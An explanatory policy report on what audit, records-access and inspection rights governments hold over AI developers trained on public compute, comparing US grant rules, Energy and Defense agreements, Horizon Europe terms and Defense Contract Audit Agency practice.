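# Audit and inspection rights over AI developers after publicly funded training

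## Public compute awards and the right to look afterwards

Governments own some of the world's largest computers, and public bodies have long lent time on them to physicists, climate scientists and engineers outside government. AI developers now apply too, because training a large model takes more computing power ("compute") than most universities and young companies can afford. An award is any agreement, whatever its legal form, by which a public body gives a developer compute or money to buy it. The developer is the recipient. An award can include an access right, which legally entitles an auditor to see specified records, premises, people or systems. The recipient may owe that access during the work, after it ends, or both.

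The right to inspect matters most after training has ended, because by then the public body has lost its simplest remedy. During training, an agency that suspects a broken promise can cut off the recipient's computing time. Once that time is used up, the recipient still has the weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained model, and can sell access to them, change them by further training or publish them for anyone to copy.

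Mistral 7B, a small language model from the French company Mistral AI, gives an idea of how long a model can stay in use after its release. Mistral AI's *Announcing Mistral 7B* thanks the operators of Leonardo, a public supercomputer in Bologna, for "their resources and help". The company released the model in September 2023 under a licence that lets anyone use, alter and resell it, and retired it in March 2025, according to its model card, Mistral AI's *Mistral 7B* (2023). By then an Italian group had trained the weights further to make a chatbot called Maestrale. In 2025 giux78, a user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reported that Maestrale ranked eighth in an Italian chatbot ranking, between two of OpenAI's models. An audit limited to Mistral's own service would not have covered Maestrale.

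### The life of an award

Suppose a company receives a million hours of computing time to train a translation model for public hospitals, and promises to use the hours for nothing else. That promise is the criterion, the rule against which an auditor judges the evidence. In an audit, the auditor compares the computing centre's logs with the company's training records and writes a conclusion. If the auditor also visits the company, loads the model and watches it translate a discharge letter, that is an inspection. If the logs and records together show that 150,000 hours went into a coding assistant, the departure from the promise is a finding. If the award had not included the words "for nothing else", the auditor would have little to report about those hours.

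| Stage | What happens | Where an audit right would act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Application | The developer describes the model, its purpose and the hours it needs | No audit yet, but the description can become a criterion |
| Terms | Both sides sign | The public body writes in the access right |
| Training | The recipient runs its jobs and saves checkpoints, copies of the weights at intervals | The auditor can check usage and make sure that the recipient keeps the evidence |
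| Closeout | The recipient files final reports and the award formally ends | The auditor can compare hours and results with the promise |
| Deployment | The recipient sells, publishes or builds on the model | The auditor can act only if the right outlasts closeout |

In practice these stages can overlap, since a developer may start selling an early version while the award is still running. The public body has its best chance of obtaining an access right before signature, when the applicant still wants the computing time. A right that ends with the computing time will usually end too soon. An allocation may last three months or a year, whereas Mistral kept its 7B model in service for eighteen months and the weights are still in circulation. The retention period, which is how long the recipient must keep its records, has to match the access right, because a five-year right is worth little if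 the recipient may delete its training logs after two.

The terms take different legal forms. A grant is federal assistance for a public purpose and, in the United States, mainly follows the rules in 2 CFR Part 200. A cooperative agreement is similar, but agency staff take a substantial part in the work. Under a procurement contract, the government buys goods or services and follows the Federal Acquisition Regulation. An "other transaction" is a federal agreement outside most of those rules, with largely negotiated terms. A user agreement is a contract that lets an outside party run work on a public supercomputer. Many of these agreements already contain a clause on records or access. A memorandum of understanding usually does not, because it records an intention to cooperate and does not itself provide resources.

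### Four questions for the auditor

An auditor who arrives after training might ask whether the recipient used the compute as promised, where the model is now deployed, what other people do with it, and whether the developer is keeping its safety promises. These questions require different evidence, held by different parties.

Compute use is the easiest to check, at least where the public body runs the machine. The centre's scheduling software records which account ran which job, when, and on how many processors. Those logs don't show what the job was training, so the auditor still needs the recipient's own records to tell a translation model from a coding assistant. Where the award is credits with a commercial cloud company, that company holds the usage logs, and the auditor needs access to them too.

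The developer's internal records show how the funded model is deployed: which products run on it, in which countries, and for which customers. But a developer will usually train the weights further, merge them with others, or use the model's outputs to teach a smaller one (distillation), then sell the result under a new name. Unless the award explicitly covers these derivative models, the recipient can truthfully say that it no longer offers the model the public paid for.

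Downstream use, meaning what customers and other parties do with the model, is even harder to audit because those parties never signed the award. A flow-down clause can oblige the recipient to write the same access terms into its licences and customer contracts. That may work for a hospital chain that buys the model through a paid service, but it does not work for Maestrale and the many other models whose weights have been released under an open licence. Their developers have no contract under which to request information from users, so an auditor can study only what is public.

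Safety promises are hard to audit because the standard can be unclear or can change. A developer may have made promises in its application, in the award, or in a safety policy on its website, and developers revise those policies. If an award merely requires the recipient to "follow its safety policy", the recipient can change the standard it will be audited against. The drafter has to specify a version of the policy, or state which changes count and who must agree to them. The audit also needs someone who knows how to test a model for dangerous abilities, because an accountant can reconcile computing hours but can't judge whether the developer really did that testing.

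### Who provides public compute

The largest American programme is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 to speed up scientific discovery with AI. The Department of Energy leads it through its 17 national laboratories. The department's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) lists early memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, as well as chipmakers, cloud companies and others. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) describes its memorandum as a framework for sharing information and coordinating, with follow-on agreements to govern any specific project, so these memoranda should not be read as compute awards.

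The programme's awards go to research teams. The first year produced 297 projects, and the latest round gave $159 million to twelve of them, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). That round's project leaders include MIT, Harvard and a fusion company, and the work ranges from enzyme design to microchips for extreme environments. Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*, reported that more companies took part in the initial 278 team awards than universities, laboratories or non-profit organisations. The Department of Energy also plans to open parts of the Genesis platform to qualified companies.

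The new machines may matter more to a drafter than the project awards. Lux, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, is the first Genesis Mission machine to go live, as Amir (2026) reported in November in *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*. It came out of a partnership model with co-investment by the government and companies and "shared computing power", according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Public-Private Partnership Model, Two Supercomputers* (2025). An official said in The Star's *US Department of Energy forms $1 billion supercomputer and AI partnership* (2025) that the department hosts the computers, the companies provide the machines and the capital, and both sides use them. Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago is developing two more systems, Solstice and Equinox, with Nvidia and Oracle. ALCF's *Genesis Mission*, a page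 from the laboratory's computing facility, describes them as being at an early stage.

Under a partnership agreement, a company could train a commercial model inside a national laboratory on hardware it paid for. It is unclear whether this counts as a public compute award, because the public supplies the site and much of the expertise, the company supplies the chips, and each could argue that the other is the beneficiary. An access right that applies to "recipients of federal compute" might well not cover the company's share of the hardware. Including the access right in the partnership agreement would be safer.

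The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) serves different users. The National Science Foundation leads it with 13 other federal agencies and 28 outside partners, and it has supported more than 600 research projects and 6,000 students since it began as a pilot in 2024. Its next phase will make room for startups and small businesses. The leading AI companies are donors to NAIRR. Anthropic offered ten climate researchers access to its Claude model, OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for research on safety and social impact, and Microsoft gave $20 million in cloud credits. An auditor checking a project that ran on Microsoft's credits would have to get the logs from Microsoft.

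In Britain, the AI Research Resource gives researchers and smaller companies time on public machines, chiefly Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge.

Developers in Europe already routinely train language models on public machines through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, the body that buys and runs supercomputers for the European Union and participating countries. One allocation on Leonardo gave the Italian company Almawave 4 million node hours over three months for its Velvet models, according to EuroHPC JU's *Velvet*. That equals roughly 1,800 nodes, the individual computers that make up the machine, running day and night. EuroHPC JU's *Minerva v. 2* records a further 7 million node hours over a year for an Italian model intended for both corporate and institutional use. A consortium of universities and companies trained EuroLLM-22B from scratch on MareNostrum 5 in Barcelona, and anyone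 may now adapt the model, according to CentraleSupélec's *Release of EuroLLM-22B, a large, fully open-source language model, trained in Europe*.

EuroHPC is adding capacity by setting up AI Factories, centres that pair an AI supercomputer with support for startups and researchers. Cineca, the consortium that runs Leonardo, says EuroHPC chose the first sites, including one in Bologna, in December 2024. Kelly (2026) reported in *EuroHPC selects Bull to lead €387m Lumi-AI supercomputer contract* that the contract for LUMI-AI, a successor to the LUMI machine in Finland, is worth €387 million.

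### Frontier developers and public machines

A frontier developer trains models at or near the highest current level of capability. No frontier developer in the United States or Europe is known to have trained a leading model on public compute. Mistral 7B is the nearest case, but it is a weak example because the model was small, though strong for its size. Mistral also thanked both the cloud company CoreWeave, for help with its cluster, and Leonardo's operators, without stating how much of the work ran where. South Korea, India, Canada and China also subsidise compute for domestic developers, so a better example may exist there.

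OpenAI has deployed models on Venado, a government supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for scientists at the national laboratories to use, but those models were already trained.

For now, resources mostly flow from AI companies to the government. Wilkinson reported that eleven companies had committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and compute credits to the Genesis Mission's industry consortium, including $1 billion from Nvidia and $200 million from OpenAI. Darío Gil, the Energy Department under secretary who directs the mission, said in March 2026 that the federal government and universities "don't have enough AI compute", according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. An access right over frontier training would therefore matter mostly in the future. The developers it could bind today are smaller companies, research consortia, and anyone who trains on the shared machines.

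### Why a contract term matters in the United States

US federal policy otherwise gives the government little right to inspect AI developers. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directs agencies to build a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities, which the director of the National Security Agency uses to decide which are "covered frontier models". Developers may then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to LaCasse's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity*. Under section 3(c), nothing in the frontier-model section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting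 requirement".

Even if a developer cooperated fully under this order, all four of the auditor's questions would remain unanswered. The review takes place before release and covers what the model can do in cyberattack and defence. It does not cover how the developer used public compute, where the model went afterwards, or whether the developer kept its safety promises. In the accord of September 2026, large developers promised to hire outside auditors. They have until 31 December to do so, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, but the government cannot enforce the accord. The commitments are only morally binding, according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

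A term in an award works differently because the recipient agrees to it in exchange for something. The order appears to allow such a term. Section 3(c) limits only what that section authorises, and section 5 preserves agencies' existing legal powers, which for many include setting conditions on their awards. An agency that used an award to require its approval before a model's release would invite the accusation that it was licensing models indirectly. A right to examine records later is much less open to that accusation, because it doesn't make release depend on the agency's permission.

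This approach is weak because a contract binds only those who sign it. A frontier developer with its own data centres can turn down public compute that comes with an unwelcome audit clause, and a company that is currently giving the government credits has little reason to accept one. But the government's bargaining position is better than the flow of credits suggests. OpenAI cites the laboratories' facilities, modelling tools and data as reasons for working with them, and a company cannot easily buy those elsewhere. If the follow-on agreements in OpenAI's memorandum ever include training on a government machine, the Department of Energy could ask for an access right in return, but would need to do so before the first job runs.

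## What existing grant and research agreements let the government see

Most federal awards already give the government a right to see the recipient's records. That right is fairly strong during the funded training and for some time afterwards. It weakens once the recipient starts selling the model, because nearly every version of the right covers only records "pertinent" to the award or the funded research, and the access rules don't define that word.

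### Grants and cooperative agreements

Four parties have a right of access under a grant: the agency that made it, the agency's inspector general (its internal watchdog), the Comptroller General (the head of Congress's audit agency), and any pass-through entity (a body that receives an award and passes part of it on). Section 200.337 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Access to records* (2024), lets each of them, or an authorised representative, see any pertinent record for audits, site visits or "any other official use". They can also interview the recipient's staff about the records or the award in general.

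Suppose the company with the hospital translation model had received a grant. Its job logs, dataset lists and checkpoint records would clearly be pertinent. A contract it signed with a hospital a year later would be harder to classify. The auditor could argue that the contract shows whether the model reached its intended users, and the company could answer that the public paid for training and had no part in the sale. The auditor's argument would be much stronger if the application promised delivery to hospitals and the award repeated that promise.

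Access lasts as long as the recipient keeps the records. Section 200.334 requires the recipient to keep them for three years after it submits its final financial report, after which it may delete them. An agency can extend this period by written notice, and if an audit starts within the three years, the recipient must keep the records until the matter is resolved. An auditor who expects to need training logs in the fifth year should therefore get the agency to send that notice before the third year ends.

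Under section 200.345, the recipient must still keep records after closeout, and the agency can still disallow costs after a later audit if it decides to do so within the retention period. Disallowing costs suits cases where the recipient misspent money. If the recipient misused computing time, the agency would first have to price the hours, so it helps if the award already sets a price.

Section 200.337 ends by barring agencies from imposing "any other access requirements" on recipients. Section 200.334 similarly bars them from requiring longer retention periods, apart from a short list of exceptions. An agency therefore probably can't add a grant clause that lets it test the weights or read every customer contract for five years. Congress could allow such a clause, because a programme's own statute takes precedence over the general grant rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's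 *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026). Without a statute, the agency can still make later deployment part of the recipient's commitments under the grant. Deployment records should then be pertinent to the grant, so the existing access right would cover them.

Universities, states and non-profit bodies that spend more than a set amount of federal award money in a year must pay for a "single audit" of the whole organisation, but this rule doesn't apply to for-profit companies. Some agencies have their own audit rules for companies, as the Energy Department does for those that receive its grants. At other agencies, a company is audited only if an official decides to audit it.

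Where the auditor reads the records also matters. The Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government documents, generally does not apply to records that stay with the recipient. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Restrictions on public access to records*, it usually does apply to copies the recipient gives the agency, subject to exemptions. A developer will therefore probably be more willing to show its training records on its own premises than to hand over copies.

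### Whether the 2026 grants rule changes access

On 29 May 2026 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and 41 other agencies proposed to rewrite the grant rules. CRS explains that the rules are currently labeled guidance, although at least 35 agencies have adopted them in regulations, and that the proposal would make them binding on their own.

The proposal is not final. OMB (2026) planned for a final rule to take effect by 1 October, but in September Congress barred the office from issuing this rule, or a substantially similar one, through 11 December, according to *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule* (AIBS, 2026), an appeal by a biologists' association that opposes the rule. AIBS adds that the National Science Foundation has removed the provisions based only on the proposal from its draft guidance, while other agencies are writing parts of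 the proposal into their policies. A drafter should therefore check the awarding agency's current terms as well as the general rules.

The proposal would change little about the government's access. It would leave sections 200.337 and 200.345 unchanged and keep the three-year retention period. It would add confidential business information to the records whose public release an agency may restrict. Under a revised section 200.503, an agency, an inspector general or Congress's auditors could arrange extra audits "only under applicable Federal statutes", which could affect an agency whose authority to audit rests on regulation alone.

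The OMB text would change the rules on termination more, letting an agency end most discretionary awards whenever it decided that doing so was in its own interest, or suspend them for up to 90 days. A suspension would give an auditor time to go through the logs before training resumed.

### Energy Department other transactions

Other transactions allow more freedom in drafting terms. For those at the Energy Department, section 930.340 of the Code of Federal Regulations (*Access to records*, 2025) gives the department an "unfettered right of timely access" to the recipient's records, including the right to copy them, but only if the records are pertinent to the award, as under a grant. Interviews with staff must relate to those records, whereas under a grant they can also cover the award in general.

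The department acts through its agreements officer, the official authorised to sign and manage the award, who may choose not to use the right. Inspectors general and the Comptroller General may have their own legal powers. Section 930.340 sets no end date and doesn't repeat the ban on further access requirements, so an agreements officer can negotiate for the kind of clause that a grants officer probably can't impose.

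### The Genesis Mission sample agreements

The Department of Energy's *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026), posted in July for Genesis Mission awards, give the best view of what an agency now writes into an AI award. One version pays a fixed sum for each milestone, so an auditor has limited reason to examine the recipient's spending. The other covers the recipient's costs and requires it to refund any excess, so cost records matter much more. The articles described here come from the milestone version.

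Article 8.22 gives the agreements officer, the department's inspector general and the Comptroller General "unrestricted access", for audits, to records pertinent to the funded research. But the auditor must give written notice, come during business hours and follow the recipient's security requirements. The security requirements could matter a great deal for model weights, since a developer may forbid anyone to take them off its systems.

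Article 8.6 is broader. The recipient must provide information, documents, site access "or other assistance" for work related to the agreement when the department or a federal auditing agency requests it. The article names several such agencies, including the Defense Contract Audit Agency (DCAA), which audits the costs of US defense contractors. An auditor who wants the company to load an old checkpoint and run it on a test set should rely on this article, because "other assistance" plausibly covers that request and a right to see records may not.

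Neither article mentions interviews, but Article 2.1 applies the regulations' other requirements for these transactions, which should include the interview right in section 930.340. It would be safer to state that right explicitly in the agreement. The auditor would at least know whom to ask for, because the recipient must give the department a yearly list of everyone working on the project. Staff can also come forward themselves, since Article 8.11 bars the recipient from using confidentiality agreements to stop them from lawfully reporting waste, fraud or abuse.

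The department can visit sites at reasonable times to review the project's results and management controls, as long as the visit doesn't unduly delay the work. After the project ends, it can review technical performance to check that the recipient met its objectives. It can also use people from outside the federal government for oversight if they first sign conflict-of-interest and non-disclosure agreements, so specialist testers could take part without any change to the sample text.

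#### How long the duties last

The recipient must keep records of the funded research for three years after it submits its final report, which is due with its last milestone, or within 90 days if the agreement ends early. The sample has no survival clause listing the duties that continue after the agreement ends. Record-keeping clearly continues, because its three-year period starts with the final report, and so does the review of technical performance. Article 8.6, which requires the recipient to assist auditors, doesn't say whether that duty continues, so a recipient could argue that it ended with the agreement.

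Either side may end the agreement without cause on 30 days' notice, so this problem could realistically arise. A sentence stating that Articles 8.6, 8.16 (on site visits) and 8.22 survive completion or termination would solve it, though the drafter would still have to choose how long they survive.

If a recipient refuses access, the department can demand compliance within a stated period of at least 30 days, withhold money it has not yet paid, and terminate the agreement. After the last milestone payment, only the demand for compliance still has much force, and it depends on remedies elsewhere in the regulations.

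#### What counts as a record of a model

The sample defines "AI Artifact" broadly, as datasets, code, models with their weights, prompts, outputs, test suites and documentation that the team creates, uses or improves under its project agreement. That covers most of what a technical auditor would want. But the access article (Article 8.22) uses older language, "books, documents, papers, or other records", and does not refer to the definition. A developer could therefore argue that weights are a product of the research and not a record of it. Adding "including AI Artifacts" to the article would remove that argument.

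The milestones supply some of the missing evidence. When the recipient delivers curated data or a model, it must certify that it has reviewed the datasets, software libraries and pre-trained models used in the work. It must also certify that it has archived its data sourcing and licensing documents and will let the department inspect them on request. This requirement may be more useful to an auditor than the general records clause, because it obliges the recipient to assemble the documents in advance.

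For the model milestone, the parties fill in how well the model must perform and how the recipient will deploy it. The recipient must also make the model available to scientists through the programme's cloud platform. Most of the milestone's safety content is in optional bracketed text, which the negotiators can delete. That text would require the model to demonstrate interpretability, control and resistance to adversarial attack, and to include design measures against misuse.

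#### Who else has to comply

Article 8.24 requires the recipient to flow down terms to subawardees and subcontractors, but only those that the law, department policy or the agreement expressly marks for it. The site-visit article requires the recipient to secure access to its subawardees' facilities, but the records article contains no similar requirement. If a small company wins the award and a cloud company runs the training under a subcontract, the cloud company may never have agreed to show the auditor its logs. The recipient remains responsible for its partners' compliance, but that doesn't give the auditor access to the logs.

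The separate project agreement governs how the team members, including any national laboratory, work together and divide their rights in data and models. The department receives a copy as part of the first milestone, although the recipient may black out sensitive business passages that aren't needed to confirm compliance. An auditor should get this copy early because it will show who holds the model.

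### Defense Department prototype agreements

The Defense Department uses agreements called other transactions to pay for prototypes under 10 USC 4022. An agreement that provides for payments above $5 million, the statute's long-standing threshold, must let the Comptroller General examine the records of the parties and of others who take part in the work. The right lasts for three years after the final payment. The statute does not give the Defense Department an equivalent right, so the department has to negotiate one.

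The audit right in section 4022 doesn't apply to a company that, in the previous year, had no other agreement giving a government body audit access. Congress wanted to attract firms that avoid government work because of its accounting demands, and a young AI developer could easily be one of them. The senior contracting official can also waive the audit clause in the public interest. An agency that copied section 4022 for compute awards would risk exempting the recipients it knew least about.

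### European grants and awards of computing time alone

Article 25 of the model grant agreement for Horizon Europe, the European Union's research programme, covers checks, reviews, audits and investigations. During the project and for two years after the final payment, the funding body can audit how the recipient carried out the work and whether it kept to the agreement. It can send outside experts, but the recipient may object to them on grounds of commercial confidentiality. The EU's anti-fraud office, public prosecutor and Court of Auditors have rights of their own.

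Recipients generally have to keep their records for five years after the final payment, so for three of those years they hold evidence that the funding body can no longer ordinarily audit. The American grant rule avoids this mismatch by allowing access for as long as the records exist. But Article 25 expressly covers compliance with the agreement's obligations, so if the agreement contains a promise about deployment, a European auditor has less need to argue over which records are pertinent.

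All of these rights depend on which kind of agreement the recipient signed. Almawave received an allocation of computing time on Leonardo, which is not in itself a Horizon Europe grant. Article 25 would therefore not apply, and the auditor would need a similar clause in the access terms. The same problem may arise with time on Isambard-AI in Britain, NAIRR allocations, and user agreements at American national laboratories. A company with only a user agreement could argue that it holds no "federal award", in which case section 200.337 would not give the auditor access. When an award provides compute but no money, the drafter should write the access right into the user agreement in full.

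Procurement contracts have their own audit clause, FAR 52.215-2, which defense auditors use. The General Services Administration, which buys for other agencies, also has a clause for language models, GSAR 552.239-7001, in effect since 19 October 2026. That clause binds companies that sell to the government, so it would not cover a developer that trains on a public machine and sells only to private customers.

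### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Who may look | At what | For how long | Staff interviews |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Federal grant | Agency, pass-through entity, inspector general, Comptroller General | Records pertinent to the award | As long as the recipient keeps them, normally at least three years after the final financial report | Yes, on the records or the award in general |
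| Energy Department other transaction | Agreements officer; others under their own powers | Records pertinent to the award | No end date in section 930.340 | Yes, on the records |
| Genesis sample agreement | The department and federal auditors, with outside help | Pertinent records, plus information, sites and assistance for related work | Records for three years after the final report; other duties unclear | Probably, through section 930.340 |
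| Defense prototype agreement above $5 million | Comptroller General; the Defense Department if it negotiates a right | Records of the parties and participants | Three years after final payment | Negotiable |
| Horizon Europe grant | Funding body, its outside experts and EU investigators | Conduct of the project and compliance with the agreement | Ordinary audits for two years after final payment | The funding body can call the recipient to review meetings |

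All five should let an auditor examine how the recipient used its compute, but the wording can still lead to disputes. Article 8.22 of the Genesis sample covers records pertinent to research "performed under this agreement". The company that spent 150,000 hours on a coding assistant instead of the hospital translator could claim that the assistant was a separate project. If that claim held, the clause would not cover the evidence of misuse. The grant rule is safer because the award paid for the hours whatever the company did with them. A drafter can avoid the dispute by covering records of "any work that used the awarded compute".

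The instruments give the government less information about deployment. The Genesis sample provides the most, because the parties must describe how the recipient will deploy the model, and the final report must list licensing agreements from the project. But that report covers only one point in time, and nothing in the sample requires the company to tell the department about derivative models it sells later. A grant auditor would be in a similar position unless the award made later deployment part of the recipient's promise.

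None of the instruments lets the auditor directly examine downstream use. Flow-down terms bind the subawardees and subcontractors who help carry out the project, not the developer's customers. A passage in Article 8.6 comes closest by letting the Comptroller General examine the recipient's contracts with other entities, but it applies only when the recipient also has funding from another federal body. Those contracts could show who the customers are and which uses the developer permits, but not what the customers actually did.

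Safety promises are slightly easier to check, provided the parties put them in the agreement. The optional text in the Genesis model milestone would give an auditor something to test at delivery, and the department could withhold payment if the model failed. During the project, the recipient must also report any incident likely to attract wide media attention, which could include a serious misuse of the model. Neither term would let the auditor check whether the developer still follows its published safety policy two years later. To allow that, the agreement would have to fix the version of the policy, require the recipient to keep its test results, and extend the access right to cover those results after closeout.

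## How defense contract auditors get and use access to records

The Defense Contract Audit Agency (DCAA) has audited US defense contractors since 1965 and now oversees about 9,000 of them. It has far more practice than most public bodies at using a right to see company records. Civilian agencies also pay DCAA for audits, so its auditors could be sent to an AI developer. The Department of Energy is among its largest outside customers, according to DCAA's *FY 2025 Management Discussion and Analysis*.

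DCAA's auditors judge whether a cost is allowable (the rules let the government pay for that kind of expense), allocable (it belongs to the contract the company charged) and reasonable (a careful business would have paid about the same).

### The audit clause, paragraph by paragraph

Most of DCAA's contractual access to records comes from the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *52.215-2 Audit and Records-Negotiation* (2020), a seven-paragraph clause that is standard in contracts the government negotiates instead of awarding by sealed bid.

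Paragraph (a) defines records as books, documents, accounting procedures and "other data, regardless of type", in any form. That definition would cover training logs and a job scheduler's database, and probably weights and checkpoints too. The older wording in the Genesis sample agreement is less clear about whether these count as records.

Under paragraph (b), the contracting officer (the official who signs and manages the contract) can audit the records behind every cost the contractor claims. DCAA usually does this as the officer's representative. It can also inspect the parts of the contractor's plants that carry out the work. The contractor must keep enough records to support its costs and is responsible for any that are missing.

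Paragraph (c) applies when the contractor had to certify that its cost or pricing data is accurate, complete and current. The auditor can then see all records related to the proposal, the negotiation, the price and the work, including internal calculations. If a company told the government that a part would cost $900 when its own buyers already had a quote for $600, the auditor could use this access to find the quote.

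Paragraph (d) gives the Comptroller General the right to examine "directly pertinent" records of transactions related to the contract or a subcontract, and to interview current employees about those transactions. The paragraph doesn't require a contractor to create or keep any record that it doesn't already keep in the ordinary course of business or under another law. A developer that normally deletes its experiment notes after a month could continue to do so without breaching paragraph (d).

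Under paragraph (e), if the contract requires cost, funding or performance reports, the contracting officer can examine the supporting material to check both the data and the procedures that produced it. This right applies regardless of how the government pays, so paragraph (e) may be the most useful one for someone drafting an AI award. An agency could require a yearly report on where a model is deployed, and use similar wording to give itself the right to check that report against the developer's customer records.

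Under paragraph (f), the contractor must make all this available at its office until three years after final payment, although some kinds of record have shorter periods. If the government terminates the contract, the three years run from the final settlement. Records that bear on a dispute must remain available until the dispute ends.

Paragraph (g), the flow-down provision, requires the contractor to put the same clause into subcontracts above a set value, but only those that pay by cost or hours, involve certified pricing data or require reports. The clause would not normally apply to a cloud company that rents out processors at a fixed list price.

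A broader version of the clause, Alternate I, dates from the 2009 economic stimulus. It gives access to inspectors general as well as the Comptroller General, and allows interviews with any officer or employee. It applies to all subcontracts, except that inspectors general can interview only the main contractor's officers and employees. It also drops the word "directly" before "pertinent", which matters because of a Supreme Court decision discussed below.

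### How contract type limits the auditor

Auditors have the right to examine costs only where the price depends on costs or hours, as it does under a cost-reimbursement contract. They have no such right under a firm fixed-price contract because the price doesn't depend on what the contractor spends. Spending matters less in the milestone version of the Genesis sample for the same reason.

Access is even narrower for commercial purchases, where the standard clause gives only the Comptroller General access to records, according to the Federal Register's *Information Collection; Examination of Records by Comptroller General and Contract Audit*. In a sealed-bid contract, the contracting officer may examine only records related to the pricing of later changes for which the company had to certify its data.

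| Type of contract | What the contracting officer and DCAA can examine | What the Comptroller General can examine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Negotiated, paid by cost or hours | Cost records and the plants doing the work | Directly pertinent records; employee interviews |
| Negotiated, fixed price, certified pricing data | Records related to the proposal, price and performance | The same |
| Negotiated, fixed price, no certified data | Only the material behind any required reports | The same |
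| Commercial, fixed price | Nothing under the standard clause | Directly pertinent records |

An AI developer will usually want the last of these arrangements. If the hospital translation company sold military hospitals a subscription at its ordinary price, the standard clause would give DCAA no right to see what the model cost to train. If the Defense Department instead paid the company's costs to develop the model, DCAA could check every hour of rented computing time.

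FAR 52.215-2 would work poorly if copied into a compute award, because paragraph (b) covers records of "costs claimed" and a recipient that trains on a public machine for free claims none. The auditor could examine very few of the recipient's records under that paragraph, even though the public had paid for all the computing. The drafter would have to base the audit right on hours used instead.

### What changed in 2026

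The June 2020 clause was still in the codified regulation on 13 March 2026. Three days later, defense contracting officers had to start using a rewritten Part 15, the part on negotiated contracts, in place of the codified text. The instruction is in the Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 15* (2026). (The Defense Department now uses that name, and a class deviation is permission to depart from the FAR across a whole group of contracts.)

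The government keeps its access to records under the new defense text. A company that proposes overhead rates for future contracts must still sign a statement that lets the government examine the supporting records, whether or not the proposal mentions them. The main audit rights are also in a statute, 10 USC 3841, which a deviation cannot repeal.

The rewritten rules are not yet permanent. *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, reports that the council that writes the FAR proposed a rule covering Part 15 and its clauses on 18 September and took comments until 19 October, but gave no date for a final version. PolicyRisk's *Feds Launch Revolutionary Acquisition Rule Cleanup* reports that another proposal in the overhaul would let contracting officers decide whether to audit the settlement when a contract ends early, an audit that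 used to be mandatory. Anyone relying on an audit right should read the clause in the signed contract rather than the current website.

The department's leaders want to reduce audits and collect more data. In an August memo, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg told officials to develop software that would draw cost information directly from contractors' financial systems. Jamison (2026), in *Pentagon Memo Seeks Access to Contractor Financial Systems*, reported that the wider push for cost data covers contracts of $10 million or more at every level of the supply chain. The Aerospace Industries Association objected that it could slow purchases and keep companies away. The memo doesn't explain how the system would work or who would pay for it.

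A second Feinberg memo, in September, directs the department to rely first on the independent audits that companies already undergo, and to keep government audits for high-risk work where no alternative exists. It would also replace special government cost accounting standards with the ordinary accounting rules that private companies follow, according to *Pentagon Memo Seeks to Eliminate Industrial Base Barriers* (Edwards, 2026). David Berteau, a former Pentagon official, called the change "a huge step" but expected a long wait before it appears in contracts (Federal News Network, *DoD moves to replace government-unique accounting standards with GAAP*, 2026). Relying on outside audits may be sensible for checking a company's costs, because nearly every large company already has its accounts audited. The same approach would be harder to use for AI safety, where an equivalent outside audit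 often doesn't exist yet.

### An incurred-cost audit from start to finish

DCAA's most familiar audit checks what a contractor has already spent. Suppose the translation company builds its hospital model under a cost-reimbursement contract with the Defense Department and claims $10 million for rented computing time in the first year.

The company has six months after the end of its financial year to submit a certified statement of its costs. DCAA then has 60 days to decide whether the submission is complete enough to audit, and returns it if it isn't. By law, DCAA must finish the audit within a year of receiving an adequate submission. The average audit took 204 days in fiscal 2024, according to DCAA's *Report to Congress on FY 2024 Activities* (2025).

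DCAA audits high-risk incurred cost submissions and a sample of low-risk ones, and closes the rest with a short memo. In fiscal 2024 it issued 530 full reports on incurred costs and 3,058 memos, so about one submission in seven got a full audit. Those audits covered three-quarters of the money. A young AI company with large cost claims and an untested accounting system would probably count as high risk.

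The auditor meets the company's staff, asks them to show how an expense gets from an invoice into the claim, and sends a written records request with a due date. For a publicly funded training run, the request would cover the general ledger, payroll, the cloud supplier's contract and invoices, and the job logs.

The auditor first checks that the $10 million in the claim matches the ledger, then selects individual charges to test. The auditor usually examines very large or odd charges individually, and takes a sample of the others. For each charge, the auditor looks for an invoice, proof of payment and evidence that the charge benefited the contract. The auditor can apply the error rate from a statistical sample to the untested charges, but can't simply project errors found in charges picked by judgment.

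In this case the logs show that 15 percent of the computing time went into a coding assistant. The auditor drafts a finding that questions $1.5 million as not allocable to the contract and gives the company a chance to respond. The company replies that the contract benefited because its engineers used the assistant to write software for the translator. The final report includes that reply and the auditor's answer.

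DCAA can only recommend, so the contracting officer then decides. After negotiating with the company, the officer might accept that a third of the disputed time helped the translator and disallow $1 million. If the company still disagrees, it can ask for a formal decision and appeal that decision to a board of contract appeals or challenge it in the Court of Federal Claims.

Contracting officers often reject or reduce the costs that DCAA questions. Measured in dollars, they upheld 31.4 percent of its incurred-cost exceptions (DCAA's term for costs or practices that break the rules) in fiscal 2024 and 42.6 percent in fiscal 2025, according to Reynolds's *DCAA Annual Report to Congress*. Auditors may question too much, or contracting officers may concede costs to get contracts closed, and the figures don't separate the two.

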